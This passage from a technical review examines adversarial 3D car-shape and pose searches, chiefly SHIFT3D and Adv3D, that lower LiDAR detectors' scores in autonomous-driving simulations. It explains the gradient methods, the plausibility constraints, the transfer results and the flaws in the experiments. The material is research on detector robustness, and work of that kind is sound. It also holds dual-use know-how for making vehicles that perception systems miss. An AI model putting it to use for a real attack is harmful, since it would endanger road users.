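The whole search, as Chen and colleagues set it out, is ordinary gradient descent with a rendering step in the middle. The program works out the beam directions once, inserts the starting car, and then repeats the following 40 times:

1. Compute dL/dz for the current scan.
2. Replace z with z − 0.01 × dL/dz.
3. Insert the new car into the original scan, and record which beams now hit it.
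4. Run the detector and compute the new loss.
5. If the car satisfies the placement rules and the loss is the lowest so far, save z.

In the sphere example, suppose the loss rises by 0.3 for every metre that the central point moves away from the sensor, and by 0.1 for every metre that the point on the beam at 0.8 m does. The gradient of the loss with respect to the radius is then 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1.67), or about −0.47. The gradient is negative, so a larger sphere has a lower loss. With the learning rate of 0.01, one step increases the radius from 1 m to 1.0047 m, or by about 5 mm.

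The program keeps the best code it has found, not the last one, which makes sense because a step that looks good from the gradient can turn out badly once beams start to hit or miss. Chen and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.01 gave the lowest threshold-recall AUC. In their search, the detection score fell smoothly, so the saved steps also provide a series of cars that get gradually harder to detect.

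Each search uses one car in one position in one scene and returns the best of 40 nearby shapes. A different starting car might have led to a worse failure. The search can therefore find a shape that is hard for a detector, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Moving the car without reshaping it

The same method can keep the shape fixed and search for a position in which the detector misses the car. The search is then over six numbers, three for location and three for rotation. Chen and colleagues calculate in the car's coordinates, where the car stays still and the sensor and its beams move around it, but the effect is easier to picture from the sensor. If the sphere moves 1 cm sideways towards the beam at 0.8 m, that beam becomes 1.33 cm shorter, while the length of the central beam hardly changes.

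After each step, the program pulls the car back if it has gone beyond fixed limits on distance and tilt, but it doesn't limit the heading. The car may move up to 4 m along the ground, and the 7 m sphere used during insertion allows for this movement plus 3 m for the car itself. The true box y\* has to move with the car, or the loss would reward boxes in the wrong place.

This search often places the car next to trees, bushes, fences or other vehicles, or partly behind them. Failures in these poses are much better evidence about how the detector handles clutter than about the car. Chen and colleagues report shape and pose searches separately, so readers can distinguish failures due to shape from failures due to pose.

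### What a camera would need

A LiDAR point records a distance, so an attack on a LiDAR detector needs only the slope of that distance with respect to the shape code. An attack on a camera-based detector would need the slope of every pixel's colour instead. Software that produces an image along with these slopes is called a differentiable renderer.

Niemeyer and colleagues built a differentiable renderer for implicit surfaces. Their model also has a function that assigns a colour to every point in space, and the renderer gives each pixel the colour at the point where its ray first meets the surface. When the shape changes, that point moves along the ray according to the formula above, and its colour may change. On an evenly white car the colour stays the same, so the shape gets no gradient from that pixel. A renderer with realistic lighting would help, because it would also capture the change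 in shading.

The car's outline is harder to handle. Imagine a pixel half covered by a white car, with a black wall behind it. If the car grows by a tenth of the pixel's width, the pixel goes from 50% to 60% white. Yet the part that was already white stays white, and the part that is still uncovered stays black. All of the change comes from the movement of the edge. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs*, accordingly divide the slope of a pixel into two parts:

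slope = change of colour inside the visible regions + (speed of the edge × jump in colour), added up along the edge

Ordinary automatic differentiation gives only the first part, and Wang and colleagues say the result is usually too biased to use. The outline is a more serious problem for a camera than for SHIFT3D's simulated LiDAR. A simulated LiDAR beam is a single line that either hits or misses, so the slope of its reading is correct until the reading jumps. A pixel averages over a small area, so its true slope always includes the effect of any edge within that area.

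At the outline, a ray touches the surface without entering it, so g = 0 and e · ∇ₓg = 0. SHIFT3D divides by e · ∇ₓg, so the formula for dk/dz fails at the outline, which is where the missing part of the slope is. Wang and colleagues get around this by also using rays that narrowly miss the object. They find the smallest value of g along each ray and treat the ray as part of the edge if that value is below a small limit. This introduces a slight error, but they found that their shape reconstructions still worked.

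One alternative is *DIST* (2019), which renders learned SDFs and uses the smallest distance along each ray to make a soft outline that has a gradient everywhere. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) describes changes of variables that follow the outline as it moves, and *Differentiable Rendering of Neural SDFs through Reparameterization* (2022) shows that this approach works when the SDF is a neural network. *Deep Marching Tetrahedra* (2021) converts an SDF into a mesh differentiably, so that a mesh renderer can produce the image.

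Niemeyer and colleagues had a simpler remedy for rays that wrongly hit or miss the shape. They knew the correct outline from the training images, so they penalized any departure from it. An attacker can't do this, because they are only trying to lower the detector's score and have no correct outline to match.

### Attacks on cameras that come close

The tools for a camera version of SHIFT3D therefore exist, but no published attack seems to have backpropagated a camera-based detector's gradient through an implicit surface to a learned shape code. The literature is scattered, so one could well exist. Hull and colleagues counted 15 attacks on texture and only 7 on geometry in the work they surveyed, and they attributed the difference to the field having started with 2D images.

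*MeshAdv* (2018) attacked the camera-based detector YOLOv3 by using a differentiable renderer to move the vertices of an object's mesh, but it had no learned model to keep the object plausible. The TT3D attack used an implicit representation to make adversarial geometry. It started from a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives a colour and a density for each point in space, and extracted a mesh with marching cubes. In their survey, Hull and colleagues note that the computational demands of the optimization made TT3D hard to scale.

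Among systems that don't optimize the shape code, the closest is one from 2023 that is also called *ADV3D* but is unrelated to Waabi's. Leheng Li, Qing Lian and Ying-Cong Chen render a car from a NeRF with two latent codes, one for shape and one for texture, and paste it into street images. Gradients from camera-based detectors flow back through the renderer. A NeRF represents the car as varying density, without a hard surface, so the problem of the outline largely disappears. But the team kept the shape code fixed and optimized only the texture, because an altered car body is hard to reproduce in the real world. They also had a different goal, which was to make detectors miss the objects around the car. Optimizing the shape code too would give something close to SHIFT3D for cameras, though the result might be harder to turn into a solid object.

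A simpler setting makes it possible to isolate shape in a camera image. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) optimizes a flat outline filled with a single colour, such as white, to hide a person from YOLOv3. More complex outlines worked better. A flat patch is much easier to render than a car because it has no shading and no far side.

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, attack detectors using a traffic cone made of thousands of small, oriented discs, from which they generate both camera images and LiDAR points. With access to the detectors' weights, they use gradients to choose the discs' colours. For the geometry, they push some of the discs outwards or inwards and pick the best of a set of candidates prepared in advance, because both the sensor simulation and the detector contain discrete operations. The same problem arises in SHIFT3D,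 which follows the gradient where one exists and renders again after every step.

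## Constraints that keep the shape plausible and physical

Gradient descent lowers the detector's score whether or not the result still looks like a car. Limits on the latent code keep the shape close to those the model has learned, and placement rules keep the car from floating above the road or standing inside a wall. A car that someone could build and drive would have to meet other requirements too, such as strength and room for passengers. A car that meets one of these requirements may still fail another. For example, an ordinary sedan can be placed a metre above the road, and a car with all four wheels on the ground can have a roof too low for a driver.

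### Limits on the code

SHIFT3D adds a penalty to the adversarial loss L for moving away from the starting code z₀:

total loss = L + λ|z − z₀|²

Chen and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 10 for the penalty strength λ. They used 10 for the coupe and the sports car, and 1 for the SUV, the convertible and the beach wagon. For each car, they chose the value with the lowest adversarial loss, and preferred the larger λ only when the results were close. They therefore tuned the penalty mainly for success against the detector rather than for how car-like the results looked.

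The penalty's gradient is 2λ(z − z₀). With SHIFT3D's learning rate of 0.01, it moves the code back towards z₀ at every step, by 2% of its distance from z₀ if λ is 1 and by 20% if λ is 10. If the detector's gradient had a constant length G, the code would stop at a distance of G/(2λ), where the two gradients cancel. If the detector's gradient were twice as large, the code would move twice as far, so the penalty discourages large changes but sets no maximum.

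The finished codes lie about 0.2 from their starting points on average, judging by a figure Chen and colleagues give when describing a test with added noise. At that distance, the penalty is 0.04 when λ is 1 and 0.4 when λ is 10. A single confident box on the car can add 1.84 to the loss, so hiding the car lowers the loss by far more than the penalty raises it.

The distance penalty is also the same in every direction. In the toy model from earlier, the average car has its bonnet at 1 m and its roof at 1.5 m. Moving the code from (0, 0) to (−0.8, 0) raises both by 40 cm, which gives something like a large van. Moving it to (0, −0.8) gets the same penalty, but puts the bonnet at 1.4 m and the roof at 1.1 m, so the bonnet is 30 cm higher than the roof.

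Adv3D has hard limits instead, which keep each PCA number within its range among the CAD vehicles but still allow unprecedented combinations. Suppose the toy collection holds three vehicles:

| Vehicle | Bonnet | Roof | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Off-roader | 1.30 m | 1.70 m | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Minivan | 0.90 m | 1.60 m | 0 | 0.2 |
| New code within the limits | 0.65 m | 1.35 m | 0.5 | 0.2 |

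The last row combines the sports car's z₁ with the minivan's z₂. Both numbers are within the limits, but the bonnet is 15 cm lower than any in the collection and 5 cm lower than the top of a 0.70 m wheel. PCA does not prevent this, because it only makes the numbers uncorrelated across the collection, and in these three vehicles they already are.

The length and width factors vary independently from 0.8 to 1.3, so they also allow odd proportions. The search could turn a sedan 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide into one 5.85 m long and only 1.44 m wide. A stricter rule could require every code to lie near a training vehicle's code, but the search would then find fewer new shapes.

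### Placing the car in the scene

To check whether an inserted car overlaps anything, Chen and colleagues evaluate the car's SDF, g, at the points of the original scan. They reject a placement only if g is below −0.02 at some point, which puts that point clearly inside the car. They don't state the unit of this 0.02 tolerance. It is 2 cm if the unit is metres, and about 5 cm if they use DeepSDF's scaled units. In one place they print the tolerance as −0.02, presumably by mistake, because a negative tolerance would reject every car that touches a scanned point on the road.

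This check can find overlaps only with surfaces the LiDAR recorded. A parked van usually has points only on its near side, so a car inserted behind it could extend a metre into the van without containing any points.

The rule for ground contact has a more serious problem. As printed, it requires at least one point in the original scene to have an SDF value *greater* than 0.02, and almost any placement meets that condition. If the car hangs 10 m above the road, every point on the road lies well outside it and has a positive value. A car half buried in the road would also pass if the scene included a distant wall.

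The intention must have been the reverse, that at least one point should have a value *below* 0.02, so that some scanned surface is close enough to touch. Together with the overlap rule, this would give

−0.02 ≤ smallest g over all points in the scene < 0.02

If the unit is metres, a car 1 m above an empty road fails because the smallest value is about 1, and one sunk 10 cm into the road fails because it is about −0.1. A car standing on the road passes if the scan has a point close to one of its tyres. The error may be only in the text and not in the program Chen and colleagues ran.

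The corrected rule is still crude, because it requires contact at only one point. A car hovering with its bumper against a hedge would pass, and so would one resting on its front wheels with its rear raised. The separate search over poses allows a pitch of up to 0.1 radians, which lifts one end of a 4.5 m car by 45 cm. The rule could also reject a correctly placed car, because a LiDAR leaves gaps between its rings of points on the road and may record nothing near any tyre.

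Chen and colleagues also discard placements that leave fewer than 300 LiDAR points on the car, to exclude cars hidden behind other objects. This makes a missed detection harder to attribute to a lack of data. The rule removes distant placements much more readily than near ones, because a car's apparent area shrinks with the square of its distance. A car that receives 300 points at 50 m would receive about 3,300 at 15 m. Since every car must also be 15 to 50 m away, the experiments don't cover a car at 80 m with a dozen points on it, or one at 5 m.

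The car's heading is random, so it may stand sideways across a lane. Chen and colleagues added no traffic rules because they wanted to include rare conditions. The placement rules make the scene roughly physically possible, but they don't make it typical of traffic.

The rules for overlap and contact also limit the shape, because SHIFT3D saves an altered car only if it still satisfies them. For example, it won't save a car whose underside is 10 cm below the road surface, or whose body contains part of a lamp post, however low the shape's score is.

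### What a buildable car would need

Neither system checks whether a manufacturer could make the car or whether anyone could drive it. Some requirements follow from the way the model represents a surface, and others depend entirely on the vehicles in the training collection:

| Requirement | SHIFT3D | Adv3D |
|---|---|---|
| Closed surface | Follows from the SDF | Follows from the SDF |
| Minimum thickness | No rule | No rule, though the grid loses very thin parts |
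| Smoothness | No separate penalty | No separate penalty, but only three broad components |
| Realistic overall size | Set by hand | Limits on width and length |
| Room for wheels and passengers | Training data only | Training data only |
| Strength | No rule | No rule |
| Low drag | No rule | No rule |

A closed surface does not guarantee a plausible or physical shape. It has no holes with loose edges, as a damaged mesh might, but it can be in several pieces. An SDF can represent a car with a wheel floating beside the body just as validly as a complete car. A closed part can also be far too thin to make.

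The training data protect the cabin space only indirectly. DeepSDF's training kept only the outer shell of each mesh, so the model in SHIFT3D was never trained on seats or engines. It can learn that roofs are usually well above bonnets, but not that a car needs room for what is inside it. If the search finds a lower roof that the detector handles badly, only the code penalty discourages that shape.

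Engineers can compute strength and drag from a shape, so a search could in principle include them. Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, made furniture and other objects stiffer and lowered the drag of cars by adjusting latent codes. They measured stiffness by the compliance C:

C = f · u

where f is the list of forces on the object and u the list of resulting displacements. If a person presses on a chair with 800 N and the seat sinks by 2 mm, the compliance is 1.6 joules. Thicker legs that halve the displacement also halve the compliance.

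Applying this to a car body would be harder because the calculation treats everything inside the surface as one solid material, with properties typical of wood or rigid plastic. That is reasonable for a simple chair, but a car is mostly hollow and gets much of its strength from a structure that the shape model doesn't represent.

### How optimized shapes drift

Some of Adv3D's cars had artefacts and oblong wheels despite its constraints. For SHIFT3D, Chen and colleagues show 50 randomly chosen adversarial shapes and judge most of them to be semantically meaningful. They judged the shapes by eye, without a count or independent raters.

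They also fitted codes to 8,000 real vehicles in the Waymo data and compared each adversarial shape with the nearest real one. Some pairs looked alike, but others looked quite different. Chen and colleagues suggest that the collection may be too small or too uniform, or that some of their shapes fall outside the range of real vehicles. The fitting method may also contribute to the differences, because it confined the real cars' codes to 10 directions while the attack could use all 256. Chen and colleagues regard unusual shapes as an advantage because they can expose failures that recorded traffic would not, which is a fair point only if the shapes are still cars.

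Seiler and colleagues study this problem directly, under the name manifold drift, though not in attacks on detectors. Their car experiment optimized aerodynamic drag. A full airflow simulation at every step would take too long, so they trained a neural network to predict the air pressure on the car's surface, then used the gradient of the predicted drag to update the car's latent code. As in SHIFT3D, the search follows the gradient of a neural network that may give meaningless outputs for shapes unlike those it was trained on.

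A penalty of the form λ|z − z₀|², as used in SHIFT3D, doesn't guarantee a realistic car. Seiler and colleagues used a shape model built from 836 ShapeNet cars, which represented each car with 256 vectors of 8 numbers (2,048 numbers in all). When they optimized 100 other cars, the existing methods, including plain gradient descent with this penalty, produced over-smoothed bodies, surface artefacts and missing wheels.

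Their remedy is to let the code drift for a while and then pull it back. For cars, each cycle has three parts:

1. Take 20 gradient steps towards lower predicted drag.
2. Mix the resulting code with random noise, in the proportion 0.8 to 0.2. This weakens peculiar features that the gradient steps have introduced.
3. Run a second network, the flow model, for 20 steps to turn the mixture back into a code like those of the training cars.

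The flow model learns from pairs of a noise vector x₀ and a real car's code x₁. On the straight line between them, the point at time t is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the point and the time. Following these velocities from t = 0 turns pure noise into a new car. The correction starts at t = 0.8, so it covers only the last fifth of the path and keeps much of the existing car.

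Suppose codes are single numbers and the training collection has just one car, with code 1. The gradient steps have moved the code to 1.5, and the random noise is 0. Mixing gives 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The remaining time is 0.2, so the velocity is (1 − 1.2)/0.2 = −1, which brings the code to exactly 1. This restores the real car but undoes all the progress on drag.

To avoid this, Seiler and colleagues give the flow model the drag value reached by the gradient steps, which steers it toward a realistic car with about that drag. They tested this guidance on a simpler task, reducing the volume of chairs by 70%. With guidance, all the chairs reached the target, after an average of about 335 rounds of optimization. Without it, the average was about 738, and 30% of the chairs had not reached the target after 1,000 rounds.

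To measure realism, they compared image features from rendered views of the optimized cars with the same features from real test cars. The resulting Fréchet distance is lower when the two groups look more alike:

| Method | At 10% lower predicted drag | At 30% lower predicted drag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with code penalty | 84.88 | 106.26 |
| Flow correction | 62.42 | 89.08 |

By this measure, the correction reduces the drift at both levels but doesn't stop it, and the corrected cars at 30% are less realistic than the uncorrected ones at 10%. It also increases the time per car from 53 seconds to 3 minutes 12 seconds.

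Seiler and colleagues then ran full airflow simulations on 20 cars per method. The corrected cars that should have had 30% less drag had only 17.35% less. Three of the competing methods cut drag by more, 19% to 21%, but their cars had turned into smooth blobs or their wheels had merged into the body. A blob does have less drag than a car, so a more accurate drag predictor wouldn't have solved the problem. Similarly, when a detector gives a blob a low score, that score may be correct.

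It is unclear how much of this applies to SHIFT3D. Seiler and colleagues also slimmed chairs using DeepSDF, with 256 numbers per chair as in SHIFT3D, and the correction brought no particular benefit there: the Fréchet distance was 47.37 for penalized gradient descent and 41.12 with the correction. With the larger kind of model used for the cars, the figures were 88.12 and 31.76. SHIFT3D is therefore probably less prone to drift than an attack on a modern generator. However, the chair test changed volume, which is a simple geometric quantity, and a detector's score can respond to shape in less predictable ways.

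The correction could in principle work in an adversarial search. One version needs only the gradient of the objective, which SHIFT3D already computes, and a flow model trained on the codes. It would still have to be tested on detectors to see whether the scores stay low after the correction. If the low scores came mostly from unrealistic features, pulling the shape back towards real cars would raise them again.

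### From simulation to a physical car

No one appears to have manufactured a shape from SHIFT3D or Adv3D, and both Chen and colleagues and *ADV3D* describe only simulated tests. Researchers have fabricated adversarial objects designed by moving mesh vertices, and others have arranged real objects to fool detectors, but neither kind of experiment shows how a reshaped car body would perform.

Even a physical copy with exactly the same geometry as the simulated car would give the detector a different set of points on the road. In the simulation, every surface, including the windows, stops every laser beam, but real laser light can pass through windows.

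A tester could try the shape on a real LiDAR without building a working car. The sensor records only the outside, so an opaque shell on a simple frame would be enough. If the detector missed the shell at several distances and angles but found an ordinary car's shell in the same positions, that would be good evidence that the shape works outside the simulation. A safety team deciding how urgently to fix the failure would also want to know whether any manufacturer would sell such a car, which this test would not show.

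## How far detection falls, and where the effect persists

SHIFT3D lowered a LiDAR detector's average score for five ordinary cars from 0.745 to 0.457. Chen and colleagues inserted each car into 500 random scans from the Waymo Open Dataset's validation set, which they had not used to train the detector. They ran a separate search in each scan, which gave 500 adversarial versions of each car.

The detector was PointPillars, working from the positions of the points alone. The table gives the threshold-recall AUC, which is the average of the best scores among boxes centred within 5 m of the inserted car:

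| Shape given to PointPillars | Coupe | Sports car | SUV | Convertible | Beach wagon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shape | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.681 | 0.779 | 0.745 |
| Random code at equal distance | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.728 | 0.625 | 0.746 | 0.707 |
| Optimised on PointPillars | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.469 | 0.390 | 0.514 | 0.457 |
| The same, with noise on the code | 0.469 | 0.451 | 0.473 | 0.392 | 0.519 | 0.461 |
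| Optimised on SST | 0.559 | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.461 | 0.623 | 0.552 |

The search worked about equally well on all five cars, with drops ranging from 0.265 for the beach wagon to 0.308 for the sports car. We can't tell from the AUC alone how many cars a vehicle would miss. With an average score of 0.457, a threshold of 0.5 would miss every car if they all scored 0.457, but only half of them if half scored about 0.9 and the rest almost nothing.

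### A random change of the same size

Some of the drop could come from changing the car's shape at all. To measure this, Chen and colleagues compared each adversarial shape with a random shape, whose code they picked from all those at the same distance from the starting code as the adversarial one. On average, the random shapes scored 0.038 lower than the starting cars, while the optimised shapes scored 0.288 lower. So a random change of the same size accounts for about 13% of the drop, and the rest depends on the direction of the change.

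In 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so a random step typically goes only about a sixteenth of its length along the line that the search found. On average, random steps lowered the score for each of the five cars. If the score changed in proportion to the step, random steps would raise it as often as they lowered it, so the drop suggests that the starting cars are a little easier to detect than most of their neighbours in the shape space.

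The control has two weaknesses. First, the search keeps the best of 40 shapes, while each random partner is a single draw. Taking the best of 40 random codes would be fairer, but on a rough linear estimate it would lower the random average by only about another 0.04. Second, steps of equal length in the code can change the bodywork by very different amounts, and the search may tend to find directions that change it a lot. This effect is harder to estimate, but matching random partners by the distance between the two surfaces, in centimetres, would show how much of the gap it explains.

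### Noise, other scenes and another detector

An adversarial shape is of little use to a tester unless nearby codes also lower detection. Chen and colleagues drew ten more codes around each adversarial one by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the AUC rose by at most 0.005. They describe the noise as about 5% of the average distance between the starting and finished codes, but if each of the 256 numbers in a code gets its own noise, as is usual, the total displacement is about 0.01 × √256 = 0.16, or 80% of that distance. If so, the result is much stronger than they claim, because the low scores extend over a wide region of codes.

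They also moved 500 adversarial shapes, placing each in 10 scenes at random headings, and put the starting cars in the same positions for comparison. They then divided the surroundings into 10 m by 10 m squares and averaged the difference in score within each. The adversarial shapes scored lower in every square where they had placed any, so the shapes probably don't just exploit a particular tree or parked van beside them. However, they report a map rather than an overall AUC, so it's unclear how much of the original drop remains after the move. The averages could also hide individual shapes that the detector finds as easily as the starting car.

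The second detector, SST, dates from 2022 and uses a transformer that keeps the full resolution of its input grid throughout. It detects vehicles in recorded traffic more accurately than PointPillars, with an AP of 90.0 against 82.3 in bird's-eye view on the easier of Waymo's two difficulty levels. This higher accuracy gave it little protection against the search for adversarial shapes. Shapes optimised against SST lowered its AUC from an average of 0.786 to 0.512, almost as large a drop as for PointPillars.

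When Chen and colleagues tested the SST shapes on PointPillars, the average score was 0.552. Shapes optimised on PointPillars lowered it further, to 0.457, but the transferred shapes produced about two-thirds of that drop, ranging from 59% for the beach wagon to 76% for the convertible. The random partners produced only 13%, so most of the transferred effect can't come from the cars being slightly unusual, and the two quite different networks evidently share some weaknesses.

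Chen and colleagues don't report transfer in the opposite direction, from PointPillars to SST, which might have been weaker. Cheng and colleagues tested transfer among five detectors from 2018 to 2021, using deformed spheres on car roofs, and found PointPillars the most vulnerable target. Transfer also depended heavily on the source detector. Objects designed against PointRCNN cut the AP of PointPillars by up to 57%, while those designed against Voxel R-CNN cut it by about 24%, slightly less than the 26% from an unoptimised sphere. Successful transfer between one pair of detectors is therefore weak evidence that adversarial car shapes transfer in general.

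### Changing the pose instead

Searching for a bad position is less effective than searching for a bad shape. These are the scores from PointPillars for the five starting cars in different poses:

| Pose | Coupe | Sports car | SUV | Convertible | Beach wagon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, within the same limits | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.719 | 0.611 | 0.713 | 0.686 |
| Optimised on PointPillars | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.572 |
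| Optimised on SST | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.659 | 0.601 | 0.739 | 0.677 |

The optimised poses lowered the average by 0.173, or 60% as much as the optimised shapes. Random pose changes lowered it by 0.059 and random shape changes by 0.038, so the advantage of shape is larger after subtracting these random effects. However, the two kinds of change have no common unit, and looser limits on either would alter the comparison. The hit rule may also understate the effect of the pose search, because that search often puts the car beside other vehicles, whose boxes can count as detections of the car.

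The adversarial shapes transferred from SST to PointPillars, but the poses barely did, although Chen and colleagues report high transferability for both. The transferred poses average a score of 0.677, hardly below the 0.686 of random poses, and for the coupe and the beach wagon the random poses hide the car better. The transfer looks larger in their table because it lists the starting scores from SST above the transferred scores from PointPillars. For the coupe, the listed starting score is 0.812, but its starting score on PointPillars was 0.755. The poses perhaps transferred poorly because clutter causes different problems for each network.

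### What the shapes have in common

A general pattern is more useful to a tester than a list of 2,500 adversarial cars. After looking at many of the shapes, Chen and colleagues noticed that vehicles with a low chassis very often fooled the detector. They give this as an example of a finding engineers could act on, for instance by collecting more low cars for training.

They base the observation on pictures and don't count how many adversarial shapes are lower than their starting cars. Low height alone can't explain the effect either. A sports car is normally much lower than an SUV, yet the two starting shapes have almost the same AUC, 0.756 and 0.755. Lowering a car may matter mainly because the car then intercepts fewer laser beams, or because the result is an unusual combination, such as a wagon's long roof at a sports car's height. An easy, direct test would be to lower the bodies of ordinary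 cars in 5 cm steps, without any search, and record the scores.

### Real vehicles with similar codes

If real cars resemble the adversarial ones, detectors could already be failing on the road. To look for such cars, Chen and colleagues searched the codes they had fitted to 8,000 vehicles in the Waymo scans. For each adversarial shape, they retrieved the vehicle with the nearest code, rebuilt it with DeepSDF, and inserted it in the same pose as the adversarial car. The retrieved vehicles also scored lower than the starting cars. In the five printed examples, they average 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the starting cars and 0.08 for the adversarial shapes.

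Chen and colleagues conclude that the search can lead to real objects that tend to fool the detector. This would be more convincing if the vehicles that best matched the adversarial shapes had scored lowest, but in the printed examples they didn't. The vehicles retrieved for the beach wagon and the coupe seem to be good visual matches, and they scored 0.40 and 0.33. Those retrieved for the SUV and the sports car seem to be poor matches, but the first scored 0.07 and the second 0.82, nearly as high as the starting car's 0.91. Five examples are too few to show whether resemblance to the adversarial shape causes the low scores, but these provide no evidence that it does.

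Another explanation is that almost any vehicle rebuilt from a partial scan would score lower than the starting cars, which came from complete and tidy 3D models. The experiment has no control for this. Chen and colleagues could have inserted randomly chosen vehicles from the 8,000 in the same way, just as they used random codes to check the main result. They could also have looked up how the detector scored each retrieved vehicle in its original scan, which would have tested the real car rather than a reconstruction.

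The rule for rejecting poor matches is also loose. It keeps any retrieved vehicle whose code is closer to the adversarial code than the origin of the code space is. The starting car's code is only about 0.2 from the adversarial code on average, so a retrieved vehicle could pass even if it resembles the adversarial car less than the starting car does.

The underlying idea is still plausible. In one scenario reported in *ADV3D*, the worst of 746 ordinary vehicles in an asset library lowered AP to 52.7, close to the 50.3 of the optimised shape. The claim that retrieval works on unlabelled data needs more caution. To fit a code to a vehicle, Chen and colleagues first cropped its points using a labelled box and its true pose. In an unlabelled dataset, the boxes would have to come from a detector, which might miss exactly the cars the engineer wants to find.

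### Beyond simulated scans and older detectors

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), a paper on attacking vehicles that share their detections, provides the closest physical evidence for these simulated results. In one test, a real LiDAR scanned a full-size object made of two side panels as large as a sedan's. PointPillars detected a vehicle when the object was scanned from the side, but detected nothing when it was scanned from behind, because the panels returned almost no points. In another test, with a flat screen mounted behind a real car, PointPillars missed the car from the rear. Car-sized geometry can therefore hide things from this detector outside a simulation, but neither object would pass for an ordinary car.

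SHIFT3D's scores also come from single scans. A vehicle on the road scans several times a second and can track a car through a few missed detections. The tests in other positions suggest that an adversarial shape would often keep its low score as the vehicle approached, but they don't cover one car through a continuous drive. In *ADV3D*, shapes optimised on recorded drives hardly reduced AP once the simulated vehicle could react.

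The rule for counting a detection as a hit can considerably change the size of a reported effect. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.7. The same rooftop objects cut the AP of PointPillars by 44% with overlap computed in three dimensions, but by only 24% with overlap computed from above. The 5 m rule in SHIFT3D is more lenient than either, because it ignores the size and heading of the box.

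The experiment covers only cars, and only detectors from 2019 and 2022. No one appears to have repeated it on detectors from 2024 to 2026. *ATLAS* tests a wide range of modern detectors on Waymo data, including some that combine several scans, but it adds and removes points instead of reshaping objects. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that high-capacity detectors are fragile when an attack shifts the positions of the points. Newer networks may therefore also be vulnerable to adversarial shapes, although shifted points need not correspond to any real surface.

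The closest test of shape on newer detectors is *OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which altered the structure of a 3D pedestrian in a driving simulator without optimising the change against any detector. Averaged over the paper's three scenes, the detection rate fell from 91% to 50% for PointRCNN and from 84% to 22% for IA-SSD, both of which work directly on the points. The rate for SAFDNet, a 2024 detector that groups the points into small cubes, fell only from 94% to 88%, and the rates for two similar detectors, HEDNet and VoxelNeXt, fell by less than 3 percentage points. But when the pedestrian was combined with other objects, such as boxes and umbrellas, SAFDNet's detection rate fell to 30%.

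## Searching the shape space without gradients

SHIFT3D lowers one detector's score in one scan, whereas Adv3D looks for a car shape that makes a complete driving system perform badly over a 20-second drive. The system detects the other vehicles, predicts where they will go, plans a path and follows it. The search varies five numbers, three for the car's shape and two for its width and length. It reruns the drive for every shape it tries and never computes a gradient.

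### Why a whole drive is hard to differentiate

Several steps in a driving system are discrete choices. Non-maximum suppression keeps one box and discards its neighbour, and many planners pick the best-scoring path from a set of candidates. As a car's shape changes gradually, such a choice usually stays the same until at some point it flips. The Waabi team chose a black-box search, which needs no gradients, because of steps like these.

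Time makes the problem worse. Let Eₜ be the self-driving vehicle's position at step t and Dₜ the steering and acceleration command it gives there. The next position depends on both, so its slope with respect to the shape code z is

dEₜ₊₁/dz = (∂Eₜ₊₁/∂Eₜ) dEₜ/dz + (∂Eₜ₊₁/∂Dₜ) dDₜ/dz

The position in turn affects the command, because it determines what the sensor records. At ten scans a second, a 20-second drive repeats this calculation 200 times. If each repetition magnified an early difference by 5%, the difference would be about 17,000 times larger at the end, and the resulting gradient would be useless for choosing a small change to the shape.

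Gradient-based attacks can still outperform gradient-free search when a good differentiable approximation is available. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes an early Bayesian search for attack patterns in the CARLA driving simulator. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) replaced the step from pattern to camera image with a differentiable approximation. Their gradient-based attack was far more effective in CARLA than a state-of-the-art Bayesian method. Their problem was easier than Adv3D's, though, because their patterns were flat rectangles on the road and the controller they attacked was a neural network.

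More recent work makes the image differentiable. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects a photorealistic simulator to a differentiable renderer, and *ALLUDE* (2026) describes using such a connection to optimise textures on 3D objects. This removes one obstacle for camera-based systems, but a planner that picks from a list would still block the gradient later in the system.

### What the search tries to make worse

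At each step of the drive, Adv3D computes a cost with three parts, and the search looks for the shape with the highest total over all the steps:

Cₜ = detection cost + λ₁ × prediction cost + λ₂ × planning cost

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are necessary because the parts have different units, and they also decide which kind of failure the search prefers. The detection cost is

−α Σ IoU × score (over correct boxes) + β Σ (1 − IoU) × score (over false boxes)

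where α and β set the balance between the two sums. Suppose a correct box has an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9, so that it contributes −0.72α. If a new shape lowers these to 0.6 and 0.5, the box contributes only −0.30α and the cost goes up. A false box that overlaps nothing and scores 0.7 adds 0.7β. Unlike SHIFT3D, this search gains from pushing a box out of place and from making the detector report cars that aren't there.

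The driving system predicts several possible paths for each vehicle. The prediction cost adds up the distances between predicted and actual positions along each path, then averages these totals over the paths. The planning cost adds two measures of discomfort in the planned path: jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and lateral acceleration, which passengers feel as a sideways push in a bend.

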